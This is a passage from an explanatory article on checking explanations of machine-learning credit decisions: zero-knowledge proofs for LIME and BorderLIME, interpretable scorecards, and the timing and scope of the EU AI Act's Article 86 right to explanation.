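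1. Before any customer applies, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a string that reveals nothing about the weights but cannot match any other set of weights, so the provider cannot switch models unnoticed. The provider can commit to LIME's settings in the same way or make them public.
2. The customer submits an input and a random number. The provider adds a secret random number to which it has already committed, and uses the sum to generate the variations on the input that LIME needs. Neither side can steer them.
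3. The provider returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that it followed the agreed procedure with the committed weights. The proof does not disclose the weights.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof.

LIME chooses the weighted sum with the lowest total error, and repeating that search inside a proof would be slow. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues instead have the provider supply a solution to a companion problem. The value of that solution can never exceed the lowest possible error. If the provider's weighted sum has an error of 5.02 and the companion solution has a value of 5.00, the sum's error is at most 0.02 above the lowest possible. The customer can confirm this without knowing how the provider found the weighted sum or the companion solution.

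The tests also included BorderLIME, a variant of LIME that first moves from the input to a nearby point where the model gives the opposite answer. Far from the decision boundary, the model may give the same answer for every variation of the input that LIME tries, leaving LIME no difference to explain. The table lists the resources needed for a neural network.

| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
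| Time to generate the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

This overhead is acceptable for a loan decision, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units and used between 14 and 23 features. Each proof covers the model's answers to all 300 variations, so proofs for a much larger model would require far more computation.

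Unlike pooling, a cryptographic proof lets each customer check their own explanation in a fraction of a second. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues object that consistency checks like those of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg put the whole burden on customers, who would have to collect many decisions and explanations. A proof moves most of the work to the provider. It also avoids the problem of small regions, because the customer verifies the calculation instead of inferring its quality from other people's decisions.

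The proof shows that the explanation is what LIME returns for the committed model, but not that LIME describes the model well. Suppose a lender counts income only up to a cap. An applicant who earns more than the cap could verify that LIME gives income a weight of about zero, and still wrongly conclude that income had not helped. The proof also does not rule out that developers trained the model to make biased decisions with harmless-looking explanations. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues refer to separate work on proving how a developer trained a model, and describe their system as one of several things that trustworthy explanations need.

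### Models that people can read

Another remedy is to do without explainers. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued for this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She points out that if an explanation matched a black box completely, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use it instead. She also disputes the common belief that simple models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features.

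A published scorecard is an explanation whose region covers everybody, so λ is 1. The refused applicant in the first section could calculate their own score and see that their district lowered it by 20 points, and other applicants could check their scores too. If the lender departed from the published rules in more than 1% of cases, 299 randomly chosen applicants who did this would have a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy.

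This works only if the lender publishes the model, and many companies want to keep theirs secret. A simple model that stays secret is as hard for a customer to check as a complicated one. People who can read a model may also still miss its faults. In the experiments with apartment prices, people who saw the model's weights were at first worse at correcting its mistakes.

Bordt and colleagues expect that most of their criticism would not apply to models that people can read, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings. They also warn that banning black boxes could hold back innovation. They argue that using a black box always gives its operator some discretion, and that anyone unwilling to allow this has to insist on a simpler model.

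### The right to an explanation in the European Union

When Bordt and colleagues examined the European Union's draft AI Act, they found no general duty to explain decisions. The final Act includes one for certain decisions, in Article 86. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) describes how the European consumer organisation had called for such a right. The wording, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, has three conditions:

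- An organisation has based a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system from a list in the Act. The list covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, including credit. The right excludes one item on it, critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

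That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of how the system contributed to the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. The organisation that used the system must provide them, but it may have bought the system from someone else and be unable to examine it. The provision does not prescribe an explanation method or give the recipient a way to check the answer. BEUC wants the explanations to let consumers challenge decisions effectively, which would require the explanations to be true.

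The starting date of the right to an explanation is not entirely clear. The Austrian Social Ministry (2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, and the Act did become generally applicable on that day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which of the listed systems count as high-risk. Those rules, in Chapter III, now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone.

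The right has therefore formally existed since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying those do not yet apply. It is uncertain whether anyone can enforce the right before December 2027. The duty to register high-risk systems has a similar problem. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* reports that the Omnibus kept the article containing this duty but changed the timetable around it.

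Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use when the postponed rules take effect is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Article 86 might therefore never require a private lender to explain a refusal if the lender introduced its model before December 2027 and never significantly changed its design.

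The European Union has strengthened one way of checking what companies say. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can now order companies to provide access to their systems as well as explanations of them. It can also appoint independent auditors and fine companies that supply misleading information. These powers mainly cover systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, so a national authority would normally oversee a bank's credit model.
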